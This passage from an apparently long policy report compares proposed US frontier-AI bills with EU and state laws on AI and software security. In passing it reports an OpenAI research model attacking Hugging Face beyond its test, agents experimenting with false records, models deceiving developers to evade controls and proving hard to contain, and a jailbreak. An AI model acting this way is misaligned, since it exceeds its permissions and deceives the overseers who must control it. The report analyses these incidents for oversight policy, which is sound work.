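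A country can limit Saxe's supply chain risk by choosing what the model may do. A model that reads logs on an isolated computer can miss things or mislead its users, but it cannot damage a power grid. Letting the same model run commands on the grid's servers requires much more trust, and a poor country is less likely to have specialists who could check the model's work.

Moonshot's filtering hurts these countries more than most others. A Glasswing partner that needs an exploit to confirm a flaw can ask Mythos 5 for one. A response team in Jakarta that relies on K3.1 Pro gets the weakened version and would have to retrain the model, just as an attacker would, to restore the missing skill.

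## Proposed and existing laws

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. Each would let the Commerce Department block a dangerous model. When the department acted against Claude Fable 5 in June, it had to improvise by using export law. California and the EU already regulate frontier AI developers, mostly by requiring them to assess risks and report incidents. The EU has also begun to regulate the companies whose software these models can attack.

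### Three bills in Congress

According to Cybersecurity Dive, the FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page June draft that would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk assessments and hire licensed auditors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the core of it as a separate House bill in July. Trahan released a revised version in November without Obernolte, though she says they are still discussing it.

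Democratic senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. The table draws on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Bill | Who tests the models | What a developer needs before release |
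|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | No approval, and there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the company | Government testing, and compliance with federal safety standards |

The choice of testers matters because a developer has good reasons to want a favorable report. Private auditors can probably hire faster than the government, but AI companies would be their main customers. Government evaluators don't have that conflict of interest, though CAISI would need many more specialists to place some in every leading company.

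The July version of the FRONTIER Act covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers that spend more on AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A computing threshold is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of hacking ability. It would cover a large model that is bad at finding flaws and could miss a smaller one trained on hacking exercises. The other two bills also target the most advanced models.

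Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have intervened only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, counts this restraint among the bill's strengths. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does little to set up the body that would enforce it. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, including some that harmed nobody, such as unauthorised access to a model's weights. The revised version adds AI that improves itself as a category of catastrophic risk.

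The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on liability, as it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The attack on Hugging Face is an example, since OpenAI never meant its models to attack anyone outside the test. The bill would reverse a trend in the states. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how state lawmakers moved from liability towards transparency after the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

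The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this to ban fully automated AI research. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

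The bill's main weakness is the delay before most of it takes effect. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill passed, which would be the middle of 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Open-weight models have recently taken about four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking, so by then attackers could probably download a model much better at hacking than Mythos 5.

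Congress may not pass a bill before its current term ends on 3 January, and any bill it has not passed by then has to start again. The White House may bring in outside auditors sooner, because its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them.

### Who may write stricter rules

None of the three bills would now override stronger state laws, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Two days after that report, consumer and AI safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), wrote to Senate leaders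 asking them not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

Companies dislike following different rules in each state, and the legal work can be a burden for small ones. But states can act while Congress is still debating. In November, a report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns and cap self-improving AI. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a California law could apply even to models they never release.

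### What the law already requires of developers

The EU's AI Act is the strictest law in force. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. Developers of such models have had four main duties since August 2025:

- test the model, including by trying to break its safeguards;
- assess and reduce serious risks to the EU;
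- protect the model and the computers it runs on;
- report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

The Act does not list hacking skill as a separate trigger, but the code of practice that most leading developers follow to comply names cyberattacks as one of four risks they must always assess. Developers do not need approval before releasing a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

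Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model in this class. The Commission could therefore take action against Moonshot over Kimi K3.1 Pro if the company offers it in the EU, though this would not affect existing copies.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but no state official can block a release.

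The law covers only part of the danger from hacking. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. In most of the misuse cases from 2025 and 2026, people chose the targets and reviewed the results, so even a much more damaging attack run this way might fall outside the definition.

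FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that many types of incident must also involve actual harm before developers have to report them. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, and it is arguable whether OpenAI had to report it. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a material increase in catastrophic risk. The agents' small experiments with false records may not have met that test.

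As amended, New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that a consensus is emerging, in the states and abroad, that developers should be required to publish safety frameworks. A framework is only as good as the developer's tests, which outsiders cannot easily repeat. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI regulation well beyond the state.

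Britain has no law aimed at frontier models. AISI has published some of the best evidence on what these models can do, but it needs developers' agreement to test a model before release and cannot make them act on its evidence. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek one that covers human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that such an agreement should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee asked for in September.

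### A model that never leaves its developer

The testing scheme in the June executive order starts from a planned release, so it would not apply to a model that a developer keeps for internal use. For example, a large American developer might train a model that finds zero-days better than any before it and decide that it is too dangerous to sell, but still let its own engineers use it to check code and help build the next model.

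| Law or bill | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations check the developer. In the July version, the Commerce Department could suspend even internal use in an emergency. |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs no approval, because it isn't releasing anything. The power to block dangerous models might still apply. |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model before the engineers start using it, and it must meet federal standards. |
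| EU AI Act | The main duties probably don't apply, unless the model is essential to a product or service sold in the EU. |
| California's SB 53 | The developer sends the state a summary of its own assessment of the risk from internal use, normally every three months. |

Only the SAFE AI Act would clearly require outside testing of this model before the company uses it. California law requires the company to consider the risk, but the official who reads the summary has nothing to compare it with.

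This case is becoming realistic. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

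The Hugging Face break-in supports Anthropic's point, since a research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage. Internal models are also worth stealing. The September letter from ARI and the other groups cited that summer's incidents and asked for independent examination of models before developers deploy them "both internally and externally". A law that covers only released models would give developers a reason to keep their most dangerous models in-house, where there is less scrutiny.

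Regulating internal use would slow research more than regulating releases. A developer produces many experimental versions of a model for each one it sells, and safety researchers need to run them too. If every version had to wait for an evaluator, the delays would add up quickly. The rule could instead apply when a version scores above a set level on hacking tests and the developer wants to give it tools or network access. Evaluators who work inside the company can test a model without moving its weights, but each evaluator is another person who could leak them.

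Neither SB 53 nor the EU AI Act requires a developer to tell maintainers about the flaws its model finds in their software, even if it finds 500 zero-days in its first month. The developer might keep quiet to hide how capable the model is, or because nobody has time to check the findings. A duty to report confirmed flaws would give defenders some benefit from a model they cannot use. However, the rate of reports would need a limit, because maintainers already have thousands of unresolved reports from Anthropic.

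### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

Since June, Anthropic has called for a legal power to block unsafe models. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

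Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

Anthropic's threshold is high compared with the events of 2026. The government could not have used this power against Fable 5 in June if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak revealed only minor flaws. The Hugging Face break-in also seems to have caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The Binance theft was large enough, but AI seems to have played only a small part in it. Officials would have to show that a model was about to cause a disaster of that size, and they may not know this about a new hacking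 model until attackers have it.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. That depends on whether the export powers used in June would survive a court challenge and whether the new law would replace them. After June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in both questions, and it would also benefit from a single national rule. Still, a clear threshold backed by evidence would be better than a private letter that took effect the same evening.

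OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman's aim, as quoted by Hashim and colleagues, is that people should "remain in control of the future". OpenAI also has a commercial interest in shared limits, because they would hold back its competitors as well. It already sells vetted access to its hacking models through Daybreak, so it would benefit from rules that favour such programmes.

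### Smaller developers and open models

Smaller companies often can't afford the audits and lawyers that the largest ones can. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that critics of the June draft worried that audits and compulsory data sharing could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets. The sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act replied that it spared smaller developers, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

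This is mostly convincing, because few small companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. But the July bill counted the original training together with any later substantial modification, so a startup that heavily retrained a very large open model might count as a frontier developer, even if it paid for only a tiny part of the computing. It would probably have only the lighter duties, but it would need a lawyer to confirm that.

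Approval before release would affect open models most, because their publishers can't promise to monitor users or withdraw a faulty model. If the MONITOR Act's regulator required such promises, it would in effect ban American open models above the threshold, while Chinese ones could still be downloaded. The regulator could avoid this by assessing how much a new model adds to what attackers can already get, as Anthropic's scale does for jailbreaks.

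It is reasonable to hold a developer liable for harm caused by agents it runs on its own servers. It is harder to justify the same rule after a stranger has downloaded the model's weights, removed the safeguards and given it new instructions. Unlimited liability would probably lead developers to keep their weights private, while Hugging Face's Clem Delangue and other supporters of open models argue that defenders need these models too.

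### Making companies fix their software

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must also send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. A company whose product contained PHP, for example, would have had to send a warning in October once it learned that attackers were exploiting the PHP flaw in its customers' copies.

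The duties to repair start in December 2027. Companies will be barred from selling products with known exploitable flaws and will have to provide free security updates for at least five years in most cases. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must tell its maintainers and share any fix they have written. This last duty could help the volunteers who fell behind on Anthropic's reports, because companies that profit from their code would have to do some of the work. The law largely exempts the volunteers.

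The reporting duty tells government officials about flaws before they are patched, a drawback that recalls the argument over the NSA's role in testing models. In 2023 dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a government collection of unpatched flaws would attract spies and might tempt governments to exploit the flaws themselves. The final law lets authorities delay sharing a report in exceptional cases, but a small group of officials still learns about the flaw before there is a patch.

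Governments can also speed up repairs by requiring organisations that run software to fix known flaws. In 2021 CISA ordered US federal civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, usually within two weeks for recent ones. The security company Bitsight found in 2024 that these agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines. Better staffing may explain some of the difference, but the finding suggests that deadlines work, at least where someone enforces them.

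Short deadlines would make a large difference to the hospital in the earlier patient monitor example. Cutting the manufacturer's and the hospital's delays from 60 days each to 30 would halve the 120 days in which attackers could learn from the patch, whichever AI model they used. But the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices, which have their own EU rules. Short deadlines could also lead companies to ship faulty AI-written patches.

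When the European Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost up to €29 billion, about 2% of the turnover of the market the law covers. It expected companies to save €180 billion to €290 billion a year because of fewer security incidents. These are forecasts by the law's proposer, and a small manufacturer may find the paperwork much harder to handle than the average suggests. The benefit would still be large if the savings were a quarter of the estimate.

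Nobody has published a comparable estimate for the three American bills. Anthropic and OpenAI released several generations of models in SB 53's first year, so the law has not visibly slowed developers, although they might have released more without it. Blocking models or requiring approval clearly can delay access to them. The government delayed GPT-5.6 by 12 days and kept Fable 5 from the public for 18. A 30-day approval under the MONITOR Act would use up about a seventh to a quarter of the lead that closed models have recently had over open ones at hacking. Defenders would lose that time too, unless the regulator let them use the model while it decided.
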